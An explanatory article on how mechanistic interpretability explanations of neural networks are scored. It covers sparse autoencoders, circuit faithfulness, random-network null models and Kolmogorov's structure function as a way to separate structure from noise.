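# Separating structure from noise when scoring mechanistic explanations of neural networks

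## What does it mean for an explanation of a network to fit noise?

Mechanistic interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs by examining the computation inside them. It produces explanations of which parts of a network do what, and in what order. To tell good explanations from bad ones, researchers use scores, most of which measure how closely an explanation matches the network. But an explanation can match closely either because it has captured the mechanism or because it describes accidents of the weights or the test inputs in great detail. Statisticians call the second case overfitting. Algorithmic statistics, a branch of mathematics that grew out of Andrei Kolmogorov's work, approaches the problem by counting the bits needed to state a model and the additional bits needed to state what the model leaves open.

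### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training gradually moves them, over many examples, towards values that give better outputs. Activations are the numbers the network computes at intermediate steps when it runs on an input, so they change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

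A feature is a pattern in the activations that goes with some recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in French. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a useful approximation, not a universal law. It also describes the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network holds many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

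A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used to separate such features. It is a second, simpler network that reconstructs an activation vector *h* as *ĥ*, a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in which the weights are the feature strengths. Training penalises both the squared error between *h* and *ĥ* and the size of the feature strengths, and the second penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero. A circuit is a part of the original network's computational graph, made up of components or features and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour.

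A mechanistic explanation describes how the parts of a network carry out an algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. It mentions a small transformer that had learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a method researchers understood only in retrospect. Anyone who offers that explanation claims both that the network adds correctly and that its intermediate numbers follow the steps of the Fourier method. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate activations match as well.

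### How researchers score faithfulness

The simplest score for an SAE is reconstruction error, which researchers usually state as the fraction of variance left unexplained. This is the average squared distance between the activation *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*, divided by the average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation. A score of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of one means it is no better than always guessing the mean.

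A small error in the activations may still matter a great deal to the output, so researchers also measure loss recovered. They put the reconstruction in place of the real activations, let the network run on, and compare its loss (how badly it predicts the next token) with the loss after wiping the activations out:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − reconstructed loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

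If the loss is 3.0 for the intact network, 8.0 with those activations set to zero, and 3.5 with the SAE's reconstructions in their place, then the SAE recovers 90% of the loss (4.5 / 5.0).

Wiping out or replacing a component in this way is called ablation, and it is also the main test for circuits. Researchers ablate the circuit to test whether the behaviour needs it, and ablate everything else to test whether the circuit is sufficient. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe the usual method for the second test, using subject-verb agreement as the task. They run the network on a clean input, "The book on the table", while holding every connection outside the circuit at the value it had on a corrupted input, "The books on the table". Faithfulness is the resulting shift towards singular verbs, divided by the shift in the full network.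 If the full network shifts by 0.8 and the circuit by 0.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

A circuit can score perfectly on these measures and explain nothing, because it can simply copy the network. Wu and colleagues note that the ratio is exactly 1 when the "circuit" is the entire network. Researchers prefer small circuits, but *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, says there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. A faithfulness of 0.75 also means little unless we know what the same procedure gives on a network with random weights.

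### Bits, codes and two-part descriptions

One way to charge an explanation for its size is to measure it in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one item out of eight takes three bits, and picking one out of *N* takes log₂ *N*. When some items are likelier than others, the best code gives an item of probability *p* a length of about −log₂ *p* bits. The loss of a language model is a quantity of this kind: it averages −log *p* over the tokens that actually came next. (Papers often state it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

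Now take two strings of 32 binary digits:

0101 0101 0101 0101 0101 0101 0101 0101

0110 1000 1110 0101 1100 0010 1101 0001

"Write 01 sixteen times" describes the upper string completely. The lower one looks like coin tosses, and there seems to be no better way to convey it than to copy it out.

Kolmogorov complexity makes the difference between structure and noise exact. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, on a fixed universal computer. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) uses strings of 10,000 bits as examples. A program that prints 10,000 ones needs a fixed loop and the number 10,000, which takes about 13 bits to write. A program that prints the record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost always needs about 10,000 bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Among strings of the same length, fewer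 than one in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

Two properties limit the use of K. First, changing the programming language can change K by up to a constant that does not depend on x. This constant may be larger than 32 bits, so the exact complexity of a 32-digit string means little. Second, no program can compute K for every string. With an ordinary file compressor, the length of the compressed file plus the length of the decompressor gives only an upper bound on K.

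Most data lie somewhere between pure pattern and pure coin tossing. Flip the sixth and the twenty-third digits of the alternating string:

0101 0001 0101 0101 0101 0111 0101 0101

A two-part code suits a string like this. The first part gives a model, here "the alternating string with two digits flipped", and the second identifies the actual string among those that fit the model. There are 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 ways to choose two digits, so the second part takes 9 bits. The whole description is shorter than the string itself if stating the model takes fewer than 23 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi call the two parts structural and random, and say that the structural part holds the string's meaning. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that a model expresses the essence of the data if the two parts together are as short as the shortest description of any kind. In interpretability, the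 explanation serves as the model, and the second part of the code encodes the residual, which is whatever the explanation does not account for in the activations, weights or behaviour.

### What noise can mean in a deterministic network

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so the same input always produces the same activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe the whole network exactly and repeat every experiment perfectly. There is no measurement error to filter out, and one could argue that the network contains no noise at all. Interpretability papers still often use the word "noise", in at least four different senses.

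"Noise" often means the residual of a lossy explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, splits each activation into a reconstruction and an error term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the error term's share of the variance in one language model was 0.06 at layer 0 and 0.53 at layer 22. Noise in this sense depends on the explanation, because a better SAE would shrink it. It can also have structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the activation can account for a large fraction of the error vectors.

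The weights also retain randomness from initialisation and training. To find it, researchers split a weight matrix into pieces that each map one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called the singular value. A matrix of purely random numbers has a predictable spread of singular values. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found that most singular values of trained matrices match this spread and only the largest depart from it. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) builds on that result by modelling a trained matrix as a signal matrix plus a random one, and counts the singular values inside the random range as noise.

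The boundary between structure and noise is less clear when the training data contain errors. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) describes networks trained on data with some wrong labels. The networks stored what they learned from these labels mainly in the intermediate singular values, rather than in the random bulk or the largest values. Although the wrong labels are noise in the data, a network that has memorised them uses them, so an explanation that leaves them out is wrong about the network.

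Interference comes from features whose directions overlap. Suppose "French" has the direction (1, 0) and "plural" the direction (0.6, 0.8). When a text is French and has no plural in it, a reading along the plural direction still gives 0.6. The overlap also affects the weights that connect features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) showed this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by squeezing 100 features into 20 dimensions. Some of the resulting connections served the task. Others, the interference weights, were a by-product of the squeezing, and they call these "essentially noise". When they trained a second copy from a different random seed, the useful weights were strongly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in the two copies were unrelated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are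 sparse and weakly correlated, but that correlated features can be arranged so that the overlap reinforces the signal.

Sampling error arises because every score is an average over finitely many inputs, and another batch would give a different average. It has nothing to do with the network's internals. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled each dataset 100 times, ran circuit discovery on each resample and compared the circuits. For any two circuits, on average, 56.1% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them appeared in both. If each circuit had 100 connections, they would share about 72. The circuits' outputs also differed from the full network's on 44% of inputs.

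Some variation between batches is real, though. Wu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, an early language model, prompts for the same subject-verb task fell into two groups by wording, and circuits for one group shared almost nothing with circuits for the other. More data would not remove that difference. Méloux and colleagues saw a milder effect from paraphrasing, with an overlap of 0.799, but they compared circuits built from whole datasets, where differences between single prompts partly average out.

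### When a closer fit is a worse account

An explanation overfits when part of it describes accidents of the data or weights instead of a mechanism. The string with two flipped digits shows how easily this happens. If we rewrite the model as "the alternating string with digits 6 and 23 flipped", it fits perfectly and leaves nothing to encode in the second part of the code. The total length barely changes, because about nine bits move from the second part to the first. So if the old description was as short as any other, the new one still passes the test for minimum length. But if the flips were accidents, the model now contains two facts that don't help describe the next string from the same source, and neither the fit nor the total length reveals this.

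Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). The network can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" to any output raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect.

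An explanation that lists the connection between "IN" and "utions" fits the weights better than one that omits it, but it wrongly suggests that the network has learned something about the two. The same problem can arise with whole sets of weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports an experiment on a version of the toy model of Olah and colleagues, in which keeping only the highest-ranked weights and setting the rest to zero gave a lower loss than the full network had. An exact copy of the full network's weights would therefore have been a worse account of the task than the edited version.

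Whether an interference weight counts as an accident depends partly on what the explanation is for. Olah and colleagues stress that these weights are real connections, and mention the hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. If so, an explanation meant to predict those failures needs to include the weights.

Removing the connections with the least effect on the output does not produce a short explanation either. Turner and colleagues could remove 70% of the connections this way, worsening performance by about 0.01 nats, but that leaves about 99 million, more than thirty times the number of parameters in the original network. Among the connections from "IN", they found a continuum from effective to ineffective, with no gap to show where to stop.

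## Do current scores notice when there is nothing to explain?

When the parts of an explanation range from effective to ineffective with no clear gap between them, it helps to know what the same method would find in a network with no mechanism. Researchers check this with a null model, which is a network or an explanation with the structure of interest removed. A sound scoring method should give a null model a low score, but several common methods do not.

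### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made three random versions of the models. The first was Pythia before any training. For the second, they redrew all the weights from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, so that only the scale of the weights survived. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector before the first layer. As a control, they fed the trained network a new random vector for every token, so that the word "security" had a different vector each time it appeared.

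Heap and colleagues' main score was auto-interpretability, which they measured on 100 features from each SAE. A language model reads excerpts on which a feature is active and writes a short explanation of the feature. A language model then sees excerpts with some tokens highlighted and uses the explanation to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly highlighted example gets a higher rating than a wrongly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

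In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the control fell to near chance. The random networks were also closer to the trained network than to the control in how much variance their SAEs explained. Auto-interpretability partly separated trained from random networks in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Loss recovered cannot be tested this way, because a random network predicts text so badly that there is no performance to recover.

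Auto-interpretability was also a poor measure of the SAE itself. On Pythia-1b, an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active features at a time reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, yet its features scored about the same.

One measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues took the excerpts that activated each feature most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activation across different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, so most of the random networks' features responded to one token or a handful. For example, one feature from a fully random Pythia-6.9b was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving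 Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic explanation was about nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Only the trained network had features that covered many tokens and still scored well.

Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is no evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. They recommend random baselines as a routine check. This null model tests for the noise that initialisation leaves in the weights, in the extreme case where the weights contain nothing else.

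A score can also pass one null model and fail another. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, on two image sets with labelled concepts. Scores based on matching features to labels dropped sharply in both null cases. CKNNA, which compares which items are near neighbours in two representations, dropped for the random activations but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

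### Random dictionaries on real activations

An SAE can also explain most of the variance in activations that do have structure while missing nearly all of that structure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, one design explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three of the 3,200 features.

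They then trained SAEs on real activations, mostly from Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. An SAE has an encoder, which computes which features are active, and a decoder, which holds their directions. The frozen decoder baseline fixes the directions at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trains, and the frozen encoder baseline does the same with the encoder's weights. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

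The table gives averages over three training runs of one SAE design. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a labelled property such as sentiment; guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing score is high if swapping feature values changes one fact (the model now places Paris in Japan) without changing others (people in Paris still speak French).

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
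|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The auto-interpretability score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

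The results support a narrower claim. Across two models and three layers, the baselines explained significantly less variance than the fully trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly worse at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20, and some of the remaining gaps may also be real, since each condition had only three runs. Explained variance therefore does distinguish random dictionaries from trained ones, although the artificial data show that it can fail to detect a wrong dictionary. Causal editing scores sometimes span too narrow a range to show much difference. At a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.512 and the worst baseline 0.491.

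The closest matches also come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows substantial learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out luck as the source of a close match, but training could still produce a partial one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681, though even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31.

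The noise in these baselines is in the explanation, because the network is fully trained and only the SAE has random parts. A score that stays high could reflect the SAE's initialization rather than what it learned about the network.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond, because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also by Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has the same weakness and a deeper one. The paper treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers choose a set of questions about the network, a class of explanations they would accept, and a way to measure errors, then pick the explanation with the smallest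 error on a finite sample. Like any estimate, the result needs a margin of uncertainty and a comparison with what chance would produce.

For that comparison, the paper proposes running the whole method again on many networks with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101, the lowest value possible with 100 random networks.

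Two experiments on sentiment show what this adds to ordinary statistics. In the first, the researchers ran 300 film reviews through a version of BERT (an early language model) with random weights and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. This is sampling error, as with the salmon, and correcting for the number of tests should remove it.

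The second experiment used probes, simple classifiers that learn to predict a property from the activations. On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. No correction for multiple tests would have revealed this, because the effect was large and real even though it did not depend on training.

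Guessing is still the usual baseline in interpretability. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) score a feature by showing people or language models four excerpts that activate it and one that does not, and asking them to find the odd one out. People found it 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The 20% baseline accounts for luck but not for what a random network's features would score, which could be higher because a feature that responds only to "Stark" should be easy to spot.

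Other measures do pass. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tests whether language models plan when they write poetry, by intervening on features and tracking the probability of a target word. The researchers predicted in advance that networks with random weights would show no jump in that probability, and found none in three randomly initialised networks or in three with shuffled weights.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how closely the direction one neuron writes to matches the direction another neuron reads from. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the largest cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.016 typically for random directions. The strongly matched pairs also tended to be active together on ordinary text, with a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The random-direction null model is the closest of these to interference,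 because it gives the overlap to expect between unrelated directions.

### Testing circuits

Méloux and colleagues ran a different kind of test, in which they resampled the data and left the network unchanged. Circuit discovery scores every connection by its effect on each prompt, averages the scores over prompts, and keeps the highest-scoring connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the fast approximation that most researchers use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts divides this variation by ten, so the average for any one connection may be fairly accurate. But many connections lie near the cut-off, so small errors determine which of them are included in the circuit.

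The circuit a method finds also depends on the method's settings. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, must name a year later than the one in the prompt. Six gave circuits that disagreed with the full network on about 20% of inputs, so they were equally good by that measure, but two of those six shared less than 10% of their connections with the most typical circuit. On another task, all seven circuits disagreed with the network on at least 69% of inputs. Because these were poor explanations to begin with, their instability is weaker evidence about circuits in general.

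Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if circuits from at least 100 resamples overlap by more than 0.8 on average. They also point out that instability does not prove a network has several equally good circuits, because better estimates might make the circuits converge.

Some circuits are much more stable than theirs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. Circuits from three different sets of prompts overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0, though three sets is far fewer than 100 resamples. Random connections restored almost none of the behaviour. At the size where the real circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it beat random connections by 85.6% to 93.5%.

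Resampling detects only sampling error. If a score responds to an accident of the weights, that accident persists in every resample, so the circuit will look stable.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into formal tests. They have three strict ones:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the full network on about half the inputs and worse on the other half. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
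- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of the rest of the network should be statistically unrelated to that of the full network.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that they had added at random.

The equivalence and independence tests concern noise in the sense of a residual. A circuit fails the equivalence test if removing the residual changes performance, and it fails the independence test if the residual still carries information about the task. The minimality test is used to check the circuit itself for connections that have no more effect than random ones.

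Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two from transformers compiled from a known program passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three. One names a later year, and the other identifies indirect objects, as in "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary".

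Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not show a difference, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

They also compared each circuit with 100 random circuits, which is a much easier test. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the network. Similarly, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 38 of its 160 tests of how circuits function were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, including all six against random baselines. A circuit can therefore differ greatly from random circuits and still fail every strict test.

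### Does a random network really have nothing to explain?

Heap and colleagues raise an objection to their own null model. A random network still passes on structure from its input, so an SAE that finds this structure describes the network correctly. In the case of the "Stark" feature, every "Stark" gets the same vector even when the embeddings are random, so the activations contain a direction for it. Consistent with this, scores fell to near chance in the control, where the vector changed with every occurrence.

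Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *D* holds the feature directions and *z* holds the feature strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying by a single random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but leaves the strengths the same.

A random network can pass on sparse features from its input, but it can also create the appearance of sparse features. Heap and colleagues also passed random vectors, with no features in them, through a small random network. The outputs were almost as easy to reconstruct from a few active features as the outputs for structured input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

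*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures how much of a probe's score comes from the embeddings. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For the null model, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The final layers of the trained network did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, although the gain was modest. Anyone who compared the trained network only with guessing would have credited its later layers with information about location that was already in the embeddings.

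The objection is right, then, that a high score on a random network can reflect a true description of its activations. But we can't infer a learned mechanism from that score, because a random network has no useful behaviour for a mechanism to produce. The geography experiment also shows that structure inherited from the embeddings can still be learned, since the embeddings were trained with the rest of the network. They therefore belong in the null model only if the explanation is about the layers after them.

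### How much of an explanation is noise?

If a score is just as high on a null model, a high score is no evidence of a mechanism. A score that is lower on the null model is harder to interpret, because the difference doesn't show how much of a particular explanation is noise. Shi and colleagues removed connections from the two GPT-2 circuits one by one, starting with those that seemed to matter least. The later-year circuit lost about half of its connections with no loss of faithfulness, and the indirect-object circuit could lose about 20%. Both circuits had easily beaten random circuits before these connections were removed.

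We also can't work out how many of a trained network's features are noise by comparing their average score with that of features from a random network. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.87, that doesn't mean 97% of the trained network's features are noise, because the two averages may come from quite different features. This happened in Pythia, where single-token features scored about as well as more abstract ones.

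Testing an explanation part by part comes closer to detecting when there is nothing to explain, but it can err in both directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either component alone doesn't change the output, so a test like minimality would mark both as unnecessary, although both are part of the mechanism and removing them together destroys it.

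The opposite mistake, treating noise as structure, is also possible. The useless connection from "IN" to "utions" is so strong that a comparison with random weights would be unlikely to identify it as noise.

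## How does Kolmogorov's structure function separate structure from noise?

Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to look for the boundary between structure and noise within a single piece of data, whereas tests with null models compare an explanation with something else, such as a random network. For each model length, his structure function gives the fewest bits that a model of that length can leave to noise.

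### Kolmogorov's proposal

Kolmogorov presented the idea at a conference in Tallinn in June 1973 but never published a full account. In *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) reconstruct its history from other people's reports, a photograph of the blackboard in Tallinn, and a one-paragraph abstract of a talk in Moscow on 16 April 1974. Reports of the Tallinn talk disagree about what Kolmogorov measured. It was the size of the smallest model that contains the data according to the information theorist Thomas Cover, but how typical the data are of the model according to a 1989 survey. The photograph supports Cover's version. Kolmogorov defined a version based on typicality at his Moscow seminar in 1981, where the audience apparently didn't know about the earlier talks.

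The typicality version is easier to motivate because it measures how well a model fits. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the size version "mysterious" and quote Cover recalling that he spent "many long hours" on Kolmogorov's motivation. Their main theorem shows that the two versions lead to the same curve.

### Three models of one string

Suppose *x* is a string of 1,000 binary digits, 333 of them ones, with no pattern in their order. A coin that lands on 1 a third of the time would typically produce a string like this.

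In Kolmogorov's setting, a model of *x* is a finite set *S* of strings that includes *x*. The model's complexity, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that prints every member of *S* and then halts. Identifying *x* by its position in the list of members takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. K(S) is therefore the number of bits of structure, and log₂|S| is the number of bits of noise.

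The program that lists a model's members must halt. If it could run forever without signaling that the list is complete, a very short program could list all strings of complexity at most *k*, so every string of complexity *k* would have a short model that seems to leave only noise (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016, *Algorithmic statistics*). Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in an earlier paper also called *Algorithmic Statistics*, note that the structure function becomes trivial without this requirement.

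We can compare three models of the coin string, taking its length as known.

The set of all strings of 1,000 digits costs almost nothing to state, but it leaves 1,000 bits of noise.

The set of strings with exactly 333 ones takes about 10 bits to describe, since the description must include the number of ones, which is between 0 and 1,000. There are 1000! / (333! × 667!) such strings, or about 2⁹¹³, so 913 bits of noise remain. The total is 923 bits. Because *x* has no other pattern, no description is noticeably shorter, and K(x) is also about 923 bits.

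The set that contains only *x* leaves no noise, but stating it takes all 923 bits.

These figures are approximate. The number 333 may cost less than 10 bits, for example, since it is a third of 1,000 rounded down.

### Randomness deficiency

The randomness deficiency of *x* in a model *S* measures how far *x* falls short of being a typical member:

δ(x|S) = log₂|S| − K(x|S)

K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when it receives *S* as input. The shortest way to pick out a typical member is to give its number in the list, so its deficiency is close to zero. The coin string has a deficiency of 1,000 − 923 = 77 bits among all strings of 1,000 digits, but about zero among the strings with 333 ones.

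A low deficiency means that *x* passes every simple test that nearly all members of the set pass. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that if all but one in 2ᵈ members have a property, then so does every member whose deficiency is below *d* minus the bits needed to describe the property and a constant. One such test is to count the ones. Only about one in 2⁸⁶ of all 1,000-digit strings has 333 ones or fewer. Describing the threshold takes up to 10 bits, so this test accounts for about 76 bits of the coin string's deficiency, which is nearly all of it.

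The measure applies to individual data, and it can reject a true model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine 100,000 tosses of a fair coin that all come up zero. They call a method bad if it identifies the fair coin as the source, even though that is correct, because the data are not typical of a fair coin.

### The structure function and the sufficiency line

Vereshchagin and Vitányi study three functions of a limit α on the complexity of the model. Each is a minimum over all models that contain *x* and take at most α bits to state:

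- h(α), the structure function, is the smallest log₂|S|, the number of bits that the smallest model leaves to noise.
- λ(α) is the smallest K(S) + log₂|S|, the length of the shortest two-part code.
- β(α) is the smallest δ(x|S), the randomness deficiency in the best-fitting model.

A two-part code describes *x*, so it can't be shorter than K(x), up to a constant. A model of α bits must therefore leave at least K(x) − α bits of noise. On a plot of noise bits against model bits, K(x) − α is a diagonal called the sufficiency line, and h never drops noticeably below it. For the coin string, the line runs from 923 bits of noise at α = 0 to zero at α = 923.

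When h reaches the line, the model and the noise together take no more bits than the shortest program for *x*. The model is then a sufficient statistic, the statisticians' term for a summary that keeps everything relevant in the data. The simplest such model is the minimal sufficient statistic. Its complexity is the amount of structure in *x*, and the remaining bits of K(x) are noise.

The deficiency of *x* in a sufficient model is always near zero. If there were a much shorter way to pick out *x* than its number in the list, using it in the second part of the code would give a description of *x* shorter than K(x), which is impossible.

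For the coin string, the minimal sufficient statistic is the set of strings with 333 ones. The same holds for almost every string with that many ones, since at most about one in a million of them has a complexity more than 20 bits below 913. One exception is the string of 333 ones followed by 667 zeros, which takes about 10 bits to describe and so has a deficiency of roughly 913 bits in the same set. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the set a sufficient statistic for this string too, though not a minimal one. That conflicts with the paper's definition, because the two-part code takes 923 bits.

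### From underfitting to overfitting

The table adds two more models of the coin string. The first specifies only a range for the number of ones. The second is the slice that contains *x* when the strings with 333 ones are listed in alphabetical order and cut into 2¹⁰⁰ equal slices.

| Model | Model bits | Noise bits | Total | Randomness deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 digits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 77 |
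| Strings with 250 to 374 ones | 3 | 950 | 953 | 30 |
| Strings with 333 ones | 10 | 913 | 923 | 0 |
| One slice of the strings with 333 ones | 110 | 813 | 923 | 0 |
| The string alone | 923 | 0 | 923 | 0 |

The first few bits of a model each remove many bits of noise. Three bits specify which eighth of the range from 0 to 1,000 contains the number of ones, and they remove 50 bits of noise, or about 17 per bit of model. The next seven bits make the number exact and remove another 37 bits of noise, or about five per bit. Models in this region underfit because they leave out something systematic about the string.

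Once the model gives the exact number of ones, each further bit of model removes only one bit of noise. Vereshchagin and Shen use the same slicing construction to prove that we can move bits from the noise to the model at this rate for any data, up to a logarithmic term. But the slice's extra 100 bits describe only where *x* falls in an alphabetical list, so they are noise that we have moved into the model.

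The structure function therefore defines overfitting exactly. If the minimal sufficient statistic has α₀ bits, a sufficient model with α bits contains α − α₀ bits of noise. The slice has 100 bits of noise, and the set containing only the string has 913. As with the flipped digits in the alternating string, neither the total length nor the deficiency shows this noise, because both are the same for every sufficient model.

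Kolmogorov's 1974 abstract describes a curve of this shape. A string without a short description is random in a merely "negative" sense. It is random in a positive, probabilistic sense only if the function reaches some value at a fairly small complexity and from there falls by about one bit for each bit added to the model. The 1989 survey, which Semenov and colleagues quote, gives the example of the Mona Lisa, whose minimal sufficient statistic would describe the painting "up to brush strokes".

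The theory's results hold only up to an error proportional to the logarithm of the length of the data. For 1,000 digits, the logarithm is about 10 bits, which is as large as the whole minimal sufficient statistic and not much smaller than the deficiency of 77 bits. The error matters less for longer data. With a million digits and the same share of ones, the deficiency grows to about 82,000 bits, while the logarithm grows only to about 20.

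### Why the shortest two-part code also fits best

The main theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi connects all three functions:

β(α) = h(α) + α − K(x) = λ(α) − K(x)

Both equalities hold up to logarithmic terms, in α as well as in the values of the functions. They mean that the height of the curve above the sufficiency line is the smallest randomness deficiency possible for a model of that complexity. For the coin string at α = 0, the height is 1,000 − 923 = 77 bits, which matches the first row of the table.

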